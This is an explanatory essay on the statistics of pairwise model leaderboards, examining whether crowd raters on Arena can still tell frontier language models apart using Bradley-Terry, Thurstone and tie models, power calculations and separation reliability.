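# Detecting when non-expert raters can no longer tell frontier models apart

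## What a fifty-fifty vote can mean

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and says which is better. A statistical model then turns many people's choices, over many pairs, into a scale. Psychologists were using the method in the 1920s to grade handwriting and children's drawings. Developers of large language models now use it to rank models and to collect the preference data used to train them.

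A rater compares two answers and says which is better. Expert raters have verified training or professional experience in the subject of the question, and crowd raters do not. The important property of either group is its discrimination, the ability to pick the better answer more often than chance when one answer really is better. As frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) improve, crowd raters may reach their rater limit, the point beyond which a real difference in quality no longer affects their votes.

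Votes split close to fifty-fifty when raters can no longer tell which of two models is better. They also split this way when the models are equally good or when the questions are so easy that any model gets them right, so the vote count alone can't show that raters have reached their limit.

### How the votes come about

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena* that comparisons are more practical than marks out of ten because it is hard to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading rubric. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five, but raters don't need a shared scale to say which of two answers is better.

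Training on human feedback relies on the same kind of judgement. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, trace the practice of ranking language models' answers back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's immediate predecessor to ChatGPT. Developers collect raters' choices between answers, fit a "reward model" that predicts those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that this data is sparse. A ranking site can match the same two models thousands of times, but raters typically compare a given answer in a training set with only one other answer, once. There are then no repeat votes on the same pair to correct a careless one, so the reward model has to average over different pairs.

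Public ranking sites of this kind are called arenas. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. In the version Chiang and colleagues describe, a user who can't choose may keep chatting until they can pick a winner, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, and only votes cast while the models were anonymous count towards the rankings (Arena's *FAQ*). The site lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*). Arena also shares some of the feedback with developers to help them improve their models (Arena's *How It Works*), so the same votes can serve both ranking and training.

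Anyone can vote on any subject, so these are crowd raters even when some of them know a great deal about it. They also write their own prompts, so nobody has chosen the questions to separate good models from slightly better ones.

### From votes to a score gap

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each AI model gets one number, say a for model A and b for model B, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

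P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

The fitting procedure looks for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between these numbers, so adding 10 to every model's number does not change the predictions. The analyst therefore sets one model's number to zero and measures the others relative to it.

Leaderboards then stretch and shift these numbers so that they look like Elo ratings, the scores of chess players. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this transformation "purely cosmetic", and it is. On the Elo scale, with g for the score gap between two models, the formula becomes

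P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

A should win about 91% of the time with a 400-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead, and 64% with a 100-point lead. When the gap is near zero, each additional point adds roughly 0.14 percentage points to A's expected win rate.

The gaps at the top of the text leaderboard are now much smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of Arena's boards for 16–22 November by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the top ten text models within 26 points of each other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1527, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is seventh with 1503. With that 24-point gap, the leader's expected share of votes between the two is 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or just under 53.5%. The preference margin δ is the distance of this share from one half, here about 0.035. Even GLM 5.3, in thirtieth place with 1482, should win about 44 votes in a hundred against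 the leader.

These figures are calculated as if every vote picked a winner. In the three arena datasets that Tang and colleagues examined, 30 to 40% of votes were draws, and how a site counts them affects the conversion.

The small gap between the leader and the seventh model may not reflect how much they really differ, since their order reverses on the board for web front-end work. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1824 on that board and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1769, which gives the Claude model an expected share of about 58% of the votes. But the two boards list Fable at different settings, and IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across boards, so I would not conclude much from the reversal.

 

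Still, a near-even vote on one kind of work plainly need not carry over to another.

### Thurstone's noisy rater

The Bradley–Terry model describes vote shares but doesn't explain what happens when a rater reads two answers. An older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), does. Thurstone observed that a person may judge the same two handwriting specimens differently on different days, and concluded that an item's perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value. The standard deviation of that fluctuation, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is σ in the formulas below.

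Suppose model A's answer has typical perceived quality S₁ and model B's has S₂, and write Δ for the difference S₁ − S₂. On any one occasion the rater perceives each quality with some error and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. The perceived difference then has mean Δ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two errors. A rater in a generous mood, for instance, overrates both answers, which makes r positive. Thurstone's simplest case sets r to zero and gives both answers the same σ. The standard deviation shrinks to √2σ, and

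P(rater picks A) = Φ(Δ / (√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Thurstone thought this version fit only for "rather coarse scaling", but it is enough to show where the trouble lies.

Φ reaches the text leaderboard's 53.5% at about 0.087, so Δ is 0.087 × √2 × σ, or roughly 0.12σ. The typical difference raters perceive between the two models' answers is about an eighth of the noise in how they perceive a single answer.

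Bradley–Terry is almost the same model, but it uses a slightly different bell curve, the logistic distribution, for the noise in the perceived difference. If that noise has spread s, the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/s)). Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that a − b equals Δ/s, so the score gap on a leaderboard is a quality difference already divided by the raters' noise.

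### Why votes cannot separate quality from noise

Both formulas contain Δ and σ (or s) only as a ratio, so doubling the two quantities leaves every predicted vote share unchanged. Thurstone dealt with this by making σ the unit of the scale, which works well as long as σ stays constant.

In an invented example, two models differed in quality by Δ = 1 last year, and raters perceived the quality of each answer with noise σ = 1. This year the vote is closer. The weaker model may have closed half the gap, or the gap may be unchanged but the answers have become longer and more technical, so the same raters now perceive quality with twice the noise.

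| Invented case | Δ | σ | Δ/(√2σ) | Share for the better model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 76% | 200 |
| This year, quality difference halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 64% | 99 |
| This year, noise doubled | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 64% | 99 |

The last two rows produce the same arena results for this pair. Even a million votes, enough to measure the 64% to within a tenth of a percentage point, wouldn't show which row is correct. The real 53.5% is also ambiguous, since it could come from Δ = 0.12 with σ = 1, or from Δ = 1 with σ a little above 8. The leaderboard therefore looks the same whether the models have become more alike or the raters have become less able to judge them.

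*Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) works through a version of this with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The dispersion of raters' judgments is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and one and a half times as large for C as for B. B is better than A by one unit of A's dispersion, and C is better than B by one unit of B's. The distance from B to C is therefore one and a half times the distance from A to B, yet raters notice each difference 71% of the time. In a second example, B and C are equally good and A is worse, but C is hard to evaluate, so perhaps 90 or 95% of raters prefer B to A, while only 70 or 80% prefer C to A.

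The second example is the worrying one for AI models, because the raters haven't changed. Some of the noise comes from the item being judged. A crowd that judged short, simple answers well can lose the ability to tell answers apart when they get harder to check, even if the raters are as careful as before.

An analyst also can't measure σ from the ordinary vote count alone. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* explains that every recorded judgement mixes at least two dispersions, so a single one is never recorded separately. One source of the extra information needed is control pairs, which are planted among the other pairs and whose better answer is known in advance. The share of correct picks on these pairs gives d′, a measure of discrimination. Other sources are repeat votes by the same rater and votes on the same answers by people who should perceive them with less noise.

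The claim that σ has grown is popular. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that people could easily tell GPT-4 from the weaker GPT-3.5 but are bad at evaluating the content of answers from models at or above GPT-4's level. Goedecke gives the example of asking two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. Their long, detailed answers broadly agreed but stressed different aims of the policy, and Goedecke could not say which was better. Goedecke may well have failed to detect a real difference in quality, but the answers may also have been equally good, or historians may disagree about which aim matters more. The anecdote fits all three explanations, and Goedecke could not tell which was right just from comparing the answers.

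### Five explanations of an even split

An even or nearly even vote has at least five possible explanations, and several can hold at once. Each leaves different traces.

1. There are too few votes. A model that would win 53.5% of the time in the long run can easily lose a run of a hundred votes. Confidence intervals and the spread of scores across the whole leaderboard test for this, and it makes sense to start there, since the check needs no new data.

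2. The models are equal, at least on these prompts. Nobody can prove that Δ is exactly zero. The case becomes strong when raters catch small known differences on control pairs and yet treat the two models much as they treat a placebo pair, two answers drawn from the same model.

3. The prompts do not expose the difference. Chiang and colleagues compared two models of 2023, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model picking the winners. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Thirty prompts is a small sample, and the AI model that picked the winners may have had blind spots of its own. Even so, two models that were far apart on one topic looked nearly level on another. Ties and "both are bad" votes, sorted by the difficulty of the prompt, help to detect this.

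4. The raters cannot see the difference. This is the rater limit proper, with a real Δ and a σ that swamps it. Raters in this position should do badly on control pairs of similar difficulty, and they should often contradict themselves when the same pair comes round again. Expert raters who look at the same answers may still find the difference, unless they have reached a limit of their own, which needs a separate test.

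5. The raters see the difference but value other things, or disagree about what is better. If A is more accurate and B more pleasant to read, the two advantages can cancel in the vote. Disagreement can do the same. Suppose half the raters want brief answers and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half want long ones and pick A 10% of the time. The total is exactly 50%, though hardly anyone is guessing. Thurstone saw this exception coming: extending the model from one rater to a group is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items. Measures of agreement can expose such a split, because these raters would repeat their own choices while contradicting each other. Finding out which features of an answer move the votes, such as its length or tone, tests whether one advantage is cancelling another.

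## Checking whether the votes separate the models

When a vote is close, an analyst should first check whether there were enough votes to detect a difference between the models. The number needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks, and it is in the thousands for models at the top of today's leaderboards.

### How many votes a difference needs

The better model's long-run share of votes that pick a winner can be written as ½ + δ. When δ is small, the model's share of n such votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points for 100 votes.

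The usual test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. A real difference should pass this test most of the time. Statisticians call the proportion of times it passes the power of the test, and often aim for 90%. A normally distributed quantity stays above a line 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 90% of the time, so the true share has to lie 1.28 standard errors beyond the test's threshold. This gives

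δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), and therefore n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the votes needed.

| Preference margin δ | Share for the better model | Score gap | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 0.06 | 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 0.035 | 53.5% | 24 | 2,147 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 14 | 6,575 |

The 24-point row matches the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 on the text leaderboard. A company that compared two such models using 500 votes would have about a 35% chance of detecting the difference. Otherwise, it would report no significant difference even though its raters do prefer one model on average.

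*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. In its example, 50 pilot votes split 56% to 44%, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But the standard error with 50 votes is seven percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. If it were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, but if it were 50%, no number of votes would separate the models. It is safer to choose in advance the smallest margin that would change a decision, and to collect enough votes to detect it.

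### Near-ties in real votes

Lee also measured how often real comparisons fall in the part of the table that requires many votes. In Arena votes released in 2023, Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties. Six of them (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. The median margin over all 34 pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26.

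Those models date from 2023, when a strong model could beat a weak one four times out of five. Among the top ten text models of November 2026, the expected margin between any two is below 0.04. The kind of comparison that made up the difficult sixth of Lee's sample is now normal at the top of the leaderboard.

Lee repeated the analysis on images and code. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between AI-generated images, 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before they vote, 41% of 66 model pairs had margins that small. Lee suggests that raters of code also care about readability, efficiency and the look of an interface, which running the program doesn't settle.

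These two percentages are much less reliable than the one for chat, because Lee included any comparison with at least ten decisive votes. If two models are equal, the result of ten votes will fall outside the 0.10 band about a third of the time, and an unequal pair can fall inside it by chance. The number of pairs in the code figures is also puzzling, because the dataset covers ten models, which form only 45 pairs unless each left–right order counts separately.

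MT-Bench, unlike Arena, uses a fixed set of questions with structured tasks. For pairs of models in both datasets, Lee found that results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curated prompts make each vote more informative.

Part of that ratio may come from how Lee calculated it. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, so the win rate on a prompt was either 0 or 1, and Lee's calculation counted noise in that vote as a difference between prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per question, so Lee could separate noise from differences between questions. With MT-Bench's noise added back in, the median variances are 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.3. Near-ties were also no rarer on MT-Bench (three pairs out of 15) than on Arena. It is still plausible that well-chosen prompts help,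 but Lee's data support this only modestly.

Redirecting votes towards the types of prompt that best separate the models helps even less. Lee proves that when a difference is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no allocation of votes does substantially better than sampling the types in proportion to their frequency. In a replay of the MT-Bench votes, first looking for questions that separate the models and then concentrating votes on them raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, but the same approach brought no gain on Arena's votes.

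### Showing that two models are level

"No significant difference" can mean that the models are similar or that the test had too few votes to detect a gap. Suppose 500 votes split 51% to 49%. The difference is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the leader's share runs from about 47% to 55%, so the true gap could still be large enough to matter.

To show that the votes are level, an analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst chooses a margin E that is too small to matter, such as 0.02, and then separately tests the claims that A's win rate is at least ½ + E and that it is at most ½ − E. If the analyst can reject both claims at the 5% level, the two models are equivalent to within E. An equivalent check is whether the whole 90% confidence interval for A's win rate lies between ½ − E and ½ + E.

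With 500 votes and E = 0.02, the example fails both tests. There were too few votes to establish either a difference or equivalence. If 10,000 votes had split 51% to 49%, the interval would have run from 50.2% to 51.8%. The difference would have been statistically significant, and the models would also have been equivalent to within 0.02. Both results can hold because a real difference can be too small to matter.

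Showing that two models are equivalent takes about as many votes as detecting a difference between them. If the models are exactly level, a 90% chance of showing equivalence within a margin E takes about 2.7/E² decisive votes, or nearly 6,800 for a margin of 0.02. The margin has to be fixed before anyone looks at the votes, because any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

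An equivalence test can succeed even when the models' answers differ in quality, because it measures only the votes. If raters could no longer judge quality at all, their votes would easily pass the test.

### Repeated votes and many pairs

The formulas assume that every vote is independent. If one person votes fifty times on the same two models, and happens to like A's tone, those fifty votes carry much less information than fifty votes from different people. With m votes per rater and a correlation ρ between votes by the same rater, n votes are worth only

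n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty paid raters who cast 50 votes each produce 1,000 votes. If ρ is 0.1, those are worth about 170.

The problem is usually milder on a public arena. In its first three months, Arena collected about 53,000 votes across 22 models from 19,000 internet addresses, or 2.8 votes per address. With the same ρ, the loss is about 15%. But the average can hide a few very heavy voters, so a simple safeguard is to compute confidence intervals by resampling whole raters, with all their votes, instead of single votes.

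Lee found practically no correlation between votes on the same prompt, but almost every prompt occurred only once for a given pair of models, so there was almost nothing to correlate. The relevant check here is to group votes by rater. This is feasible because Arena has released 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023 with an anonymised ID for each user. Since September 2025, the site has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

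A correlation ρ shared by the whole crowd would be more damaging than a few heavy voters, because the effective number of votes could never exceed 1/ρ, however many people voted. In Lee's example, a margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 independent votes, but a shared correlation of just 0.001 limits the effective number to 1,000, so no number of voters would be enough. Lee presents this as a deliberately pessimistic case.

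Leaderboards also involve many comparisons at once. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false positives on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. This raises the first number in the power formula from 1.96 to 3.26 and roughly doubles the votes needed for each pair, to 5.2/δ². An analyst who cares about one particular pair can avoid the correction by naming that pair before the votes come in.

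### Measuring a whole leaderboard

Arena handles the problem of many pairs cautiously, by publishing a rank spread next to each model's rank. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank is calculated the same way, counting up from the bottom with the models whose intervals lie entirely below. In the table that IT之家 published on 23 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is seventh with a score of 1503 ± 9. Only the top two models have intervals entirely above that range, so Fable could be as high as third.

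Two models' scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. The rank spread treats Gemini 4 Carbon (1527 ± 10) and Gemini 4 Neon (1513 ± 9) as tied because their intervals overlap. But if the errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is smaller than the two margins added together. Assuming these are 95% intervals, the difference is 14 ± 13.5 points, which just excludes zero. The rank spread is therefore poor at detecting small differences, although it keeps readers from reading too much into the order.

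Educational researchers have a single number for the same purpose. In comparative judgement, raters compare pairs of pupils' essays and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into marks. The field took over a statistic called scale separation reliability from the Rasch models used in educational testing, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains. It is the share of the variance in the scores that is not sampling error:

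separation reliability = (observed variance − mean error variance) / observed variance.

The observed variance is the variance of the published scores. The error variance of one score is the square of its standard error, which is the half-width of its 95% interval divided by 1.96. A reliability near 1 means sampling error contributes almost nothing to the spread of the scores. A reliability of zero means the scores differ no more than they would if all the models were equal. Negative results count as zero.

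The ten highest text scores in IT之家's table have a variance of 74.5 and a mean error variance of 11.1. Their separation reliability is (74.5 − 11.1)/74.5, or about 0.85. That is respectable by the standards of educational testing, and it means the votes at the top of the board are not pure noise.

Reliability depends heavily on which models are included. Adding the table's four lower-ranked models, in places 22 to 30, raises it to about 0.95, even though the raters are no better. It also measures only consistency, so a crowd that always preferred the longer answer would separate the models very reliably.

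#### The objection from adaptive pairing

Comparative judgement researchers also worry about adaptive pairing, which some systems use to save effort by pairing essays whose current scores are close. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then meets strong opponents, and one that loses by luck meets weak ones, which can exaggerate the differences between essays' scores. The educational researcher Tom Bramley showed in simulations in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate separation reliability, and he and Sylvia Vitello tested this on real scripts in 2019. In the adaptive part of that study, 18 raters compared 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which English pupils take at about 16.

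*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalysed those essays and attributed much of the problem to the fitting method. With few comparisons per essay, the model needs a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and the original analysis had not used an adequate one. The resulting bias was worst under adaptive pairing.

This matters for AI leaderboards because Arena also chooses its pairings adaptively, as Lee notes. The inflation is probably smaller there, since every model in the top ten has more than 4,000 votes and early luck has averaged out. An analyst with access to the votes can check this directly by randomly splitting the raters into two halves, fitting a separate leaderboard to each half and correlating the scores. Arena has released the code that produces its scores and intervals, so the fitting takes only a few lines of code.

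#### A measure of saturation from AI benchmarks

Benchmarks with fixed questions have a similar problem when the best models score nearly the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two models have the same score and falls quickly towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high saturation.

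Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and also close to the highest possible score. They call it stagnation when the models are merely alike, which could come from noise or an insensitive test as easily as from the models themselves. An arena has no highest possible score, because a better model can always win more votes. A cluster at the top of an arena can therefore only count as stagnation, and the cluster alone doesn't show the cause.

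On the text leaderboard, the index is practically zero for the top five models, where a gap of 21 points has a standard error of about 6. For places five to ten it is 0.16, which counts as "low saturation" even though the gap of 5 points is well within the error. The classes don't transfer to the leaderboard because Akhtar and colleagues deliberately inflate the error on their benchmarks by replacing the number of questions with its square root. For a test with 1,000 questions, this makes the standard error more than five times as large. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order but only 18% stayed in the same class, so the order is more trustworthy than the count of 29. Separation reliability is a more natural choice for an arena, because each score there already has an interval based on votes.

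### Six Claude models with the same score

The reliability of 0.85 for the top ten comes mostly from the first four models, which are from Google and Meta. The next six are all from Anthropic.

| Place | Model | Joined the text leaderboard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1506 ± 6 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1504 ± 4 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1503 ± 9 |
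| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1503 ± 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1503 ± 5 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 1501 ± 4 |

These scores have a variance of 2.7, while sampling error alone should produce about 7.9. The separation reliability is therefore zero, and nine months of development at one of the leading companies had no detectable effect on the votes.

When the votes can't separate a group of models, the order within that group means nothing. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) simulated three models that gave random yes-or-no answers and ranked them from pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry ranking systematically favoured one model because it had taken part in more comparisons, while accuracy scores correctly put all three at 50%.

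A shortage of votes can't explain the cluster. Claude Opus 4.6 has 84,188 votes and Claude Fable 5.2, the newest, has 5,216. The difference between their scores is zero, with a standard error of √(9² + 3²)/1.96, or 4.8 points, if the two errors are independent. The 90% interval is then ±8 points, so the better model should win at most about 51.2% of decisive votes in a direct contest. The pair passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 but would fail one with a margin of 0.01, though few people would choose between models based on a difference that small.

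Yet some of these models do differ on other work. Arena's agent leaderboard covers longer tasks in which a model uses tools and files. Rather than relying on preference votes alone, it uses behavioural signals such as whether users download the result, express disapproval or try again (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). For the week to 15 November, IT之家 lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a net improvement of 30.5% ± 3.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.5% ± 2.0. The gap of 11 percentage points is about three times its margin of error, and it was still more than 8 points a week later. On the text leaderboard, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 3 points, which is well within the margin of error.

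The models' settings don't explain this difference. Opus 5.5 runs at "High" on the text board and "Max" on the agent board, while Fable 5.2 runs at "Max" on both. Opus's higher setting on the agent board should have narrowed the gap there. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, also ranks Fable 5.2 first overall at its highest setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026).

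#### Why this is not enough to blame the raters

Fable 5.2 can be better at long tasks with tools without being better at answering the questions people type into a chat box, so the crowd isn't necessarily missing a difference in the answers it sees. If someone asks for a birthday poem or the capital of Australia, a model from February may do as well as one from November, and then the raters are right to call it a tie. Arena keeps a separate ranking for expert-level prompts partly because those prompts separate models more sharply.

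The agent board offers some evidence that raters can tell these models apart. Two of its columns reflect how users responded while they worked. On the balance of praise to complaints, Fable 5.2 scored 74% ± 13 and Opus 5.5 scored 41% ± 8. On steerability, which is higher when a model needs fewer corrections from the user, the scores were 33% and 18%, with intervals of less than two points. Ordinary users apparently react to the difference between these models when a task is long enough for it to have consequences. They may only be noticing whether the finished program runs, which is much easier than judging an explanation of contract law.

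Another problem is that these six models are grouped because their scores are adjacent in a sorted list, so reporting that the scores are close is circular. Any long leaderboard has a stretch where the scores bunch up.

It would be fairer to define the group without looking at the scores, for example as every large Claude model of 2026. In IT之家's table of 16 November, five Claude models were in the top ten, and their separation reliability was zero. But Claude Opus 4.8, which joined the board in June, was in 27th place with 1482, about 20 points below the older Opus 4.6. If its interval was around ±5, like those of other models that had been on the board for months, adding it to the five raises the reliability to 0.93. So the crowd did distinguish one Claude model from the others, and it preferred the older Opus 4.6. We can't tell from the scores whether Opus 4.8 was worse at chat or merely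 less pleasant to read.

### The spread over time

If crowd raters were gradually reaching their limit, the best models' scores should converge over the years, and they have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the best model from each company in Arena's history. In early 2023, OpenAI's led Google's by 1,322 to 1,117. A year before the report, the top four companies were about 97 points apart. By March 2026 they were within 25, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The report sensibly uses one model per company, so several similar models from the same company can't make the field look closer than it is.

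We would also expect the scores to converge if several companies had caught up with each other, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

The more recent tables don't show a steady decline in any case.

| IT之家's table of | Gap between first and tenth | Separation reliability of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | 15 points | 0.62 |
| 16 November 2026 | 29 points | 0.92 |
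| 23 November 2026 | 26 points | 0.85 |

In early September, IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5 in first place with a score of 1507, and the top ten models were barely distinguishable. By mid-November, two Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder had moved above the Claude models, and the scores had spread out again. Raters who had lost all ability to tell models apart at this level could not have produced that change. The votes therefore still separate some frontier models, although the raters may have been responding to style rather than substance.

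Three tables are weak evidence of a trend, but more data is available. In April 2026 Arena released the complete history of its leaderboards for ten arenas, with the publication date and category of every entry. Anyone can use it to compute the separation reliability of the top ten models for each date since May 2023. Arena uses the data to show that the mean score of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500. That rise shows progress against older models, but it doesn't show whether raters can still tell the newest ones apart.

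Changes in Arena's methods complicate such a history. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models partway through. These chats contain longer and harder prompts, and their votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers, so Arena added corrections for both biases. A jump in the spread around that date could come from the new votes rather than from the models or the raters. Arena also publishes the text leaderboard with and without an adjustment for the style of answers, and a series that switches between the two versions couldn't be used to track the spread.

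It would be more informative to use the history to follow the same two models over time. If the developers don't update the models, their quality stays the same, so a shrinking gap would have to come from the raters or their prompts. The published scores aren't suited to this because they include old votes. Claude Opus 4.6's score went from 1505 to 1503 between early September and late November, but about 72,000 of its 84,000 votes were already counted in September. An analyst would have to fit each month's votes separately, using pairs whose scores clearly differed at the start, and hold the mix of prompts constant.

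## Reading ties and "both are bad" votes

A rising tie rate is an unreliable sign that raters can no longer tell two models apart. Raters who see no difference ought to press "tie" more often, but the tie rate barely changes as two models' scores converge. It also depends heavily on the prompts and on the question the site asks, and it can even fall when raters get worse at judging.

A "tie" here means any vote that picks neither answer. A "plain tie" is a vote cast with the "tie" button rather than "both are bad".

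### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added them by assuming that a rater picks a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, η. With a and b for the two models' numbers, as before,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a − η))),

and the remaining votes are ties. If η is zero, nobody ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

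Davidson's version, from 1970, keeps the odds of A against B among decisive votes exactly as they are in Bradley–Terry. Write π_A for e^a and π_B for e^b. Then

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B)),

and the probability that A wins has the same denominator with π_A on top. The parameter ν measures how readily raters tie. Two equal models tie ν/(2 + ν) of the time, which is one third when ν = 1. The table sets η so that Rao and Kupper's formula also gives one third for equal models.

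| Score gap | Better model's share of decisive votes | Tie rate, Davidson (ν = 1) | Tie rate, Rao–Kupper (η = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 53.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 64% | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| 200 | 76% | 29.9% | 28.2% |
| 400 | 91% | 22.3% | 17.1% |

The top ten text models are within 26 points of each other, and the tie rate barely changes over that range. Under Davidson's formula, equal models tie 33.33% of the time and models 24 points apart tie 33.28% of the time. Detecting a 24-point gap by counting ties would take more than eight million votes, even if the analyst knew the exact tie rate for equal models. Detecting it by counting wins takes about 2,100 decisive votes.

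Both formulas use one tie parameter for every pair of models, and this turned out to fit Arena's votes badly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. They gave each pair its own parameter instead. With 150 models that would mean 11,175 parameters, so they built each one from a few numbers per model:

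ln ν_AB = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A.

Here g_A and g_B are short lists of numbers that the analyst fits to the votes, and φ_A and φ_B are lists of constants fixed in advance. With one number in each list, 150 models need only 150 tie parameters. This "factored" model cut the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. How often two models tie therefore depends a good deal on the pair, so a change in an arena's line-up can by itself change the overall tie rate.

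### Noisier raters can tie less often

Suppose, in Thurstone's model, that a rater picks a winner only when the perceived difference is larger than τ. The probability of a tie is then

P(tie) = Φ((τ − Δ)/(√2σ)) − Φ((−τ − Δ)/(√2σ)).

The earlier invented example had two explanations for a closer vote, and the vote share could not separate them. The tie rate sometimes can.

| Invented case | Δ | σ | τ | Better model's share if nobody may tie | Tie rate |
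|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 76% | 26% |
| This year, quality difference halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 64% | 31% |
| This year, noise doubled | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 64% | 16% |
| This year, noise and threshold doubled | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 64% | 31% |

When the noise in raters' impressions doubles and the threshold for picking a winner stays the same, ties become rarer because more impressions land beyond the threshold on one side or the other. These raters pick a winner more often even though they judge less accurately.

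If the raters notice they are struggling and raise their threshold τ in proportion, the tie rate rises to 31%, as it would if the models had become more alike. A rising tie rate could therefore mean either that the models are more alike or that raters are less able to tell them apart, and a falling rate doesn't rule out the second explanation. An analyst would need to know how τ changed, which ordinary votes don't record.

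### Easy prompts, close scores and similar answers

Tang and colleagues argue that ties mostly reflect the prompt. If a question is very easy, both models get it right, whatever their overall strength.

Rating systems normally pull two models' scores together after a tie. Tang and colleagues first tested whether skipping this update improves predictions. They replayed about 106,000 votes on text, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images in order, predicting each result from the scores so far, once with updates after ties and once without. Skipping the updates improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though ties still counted among the results to predict. With Bradley–Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, while leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference. The average relative gain was small, ranging from 0.5%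 to 3.0% depending on the rating system.

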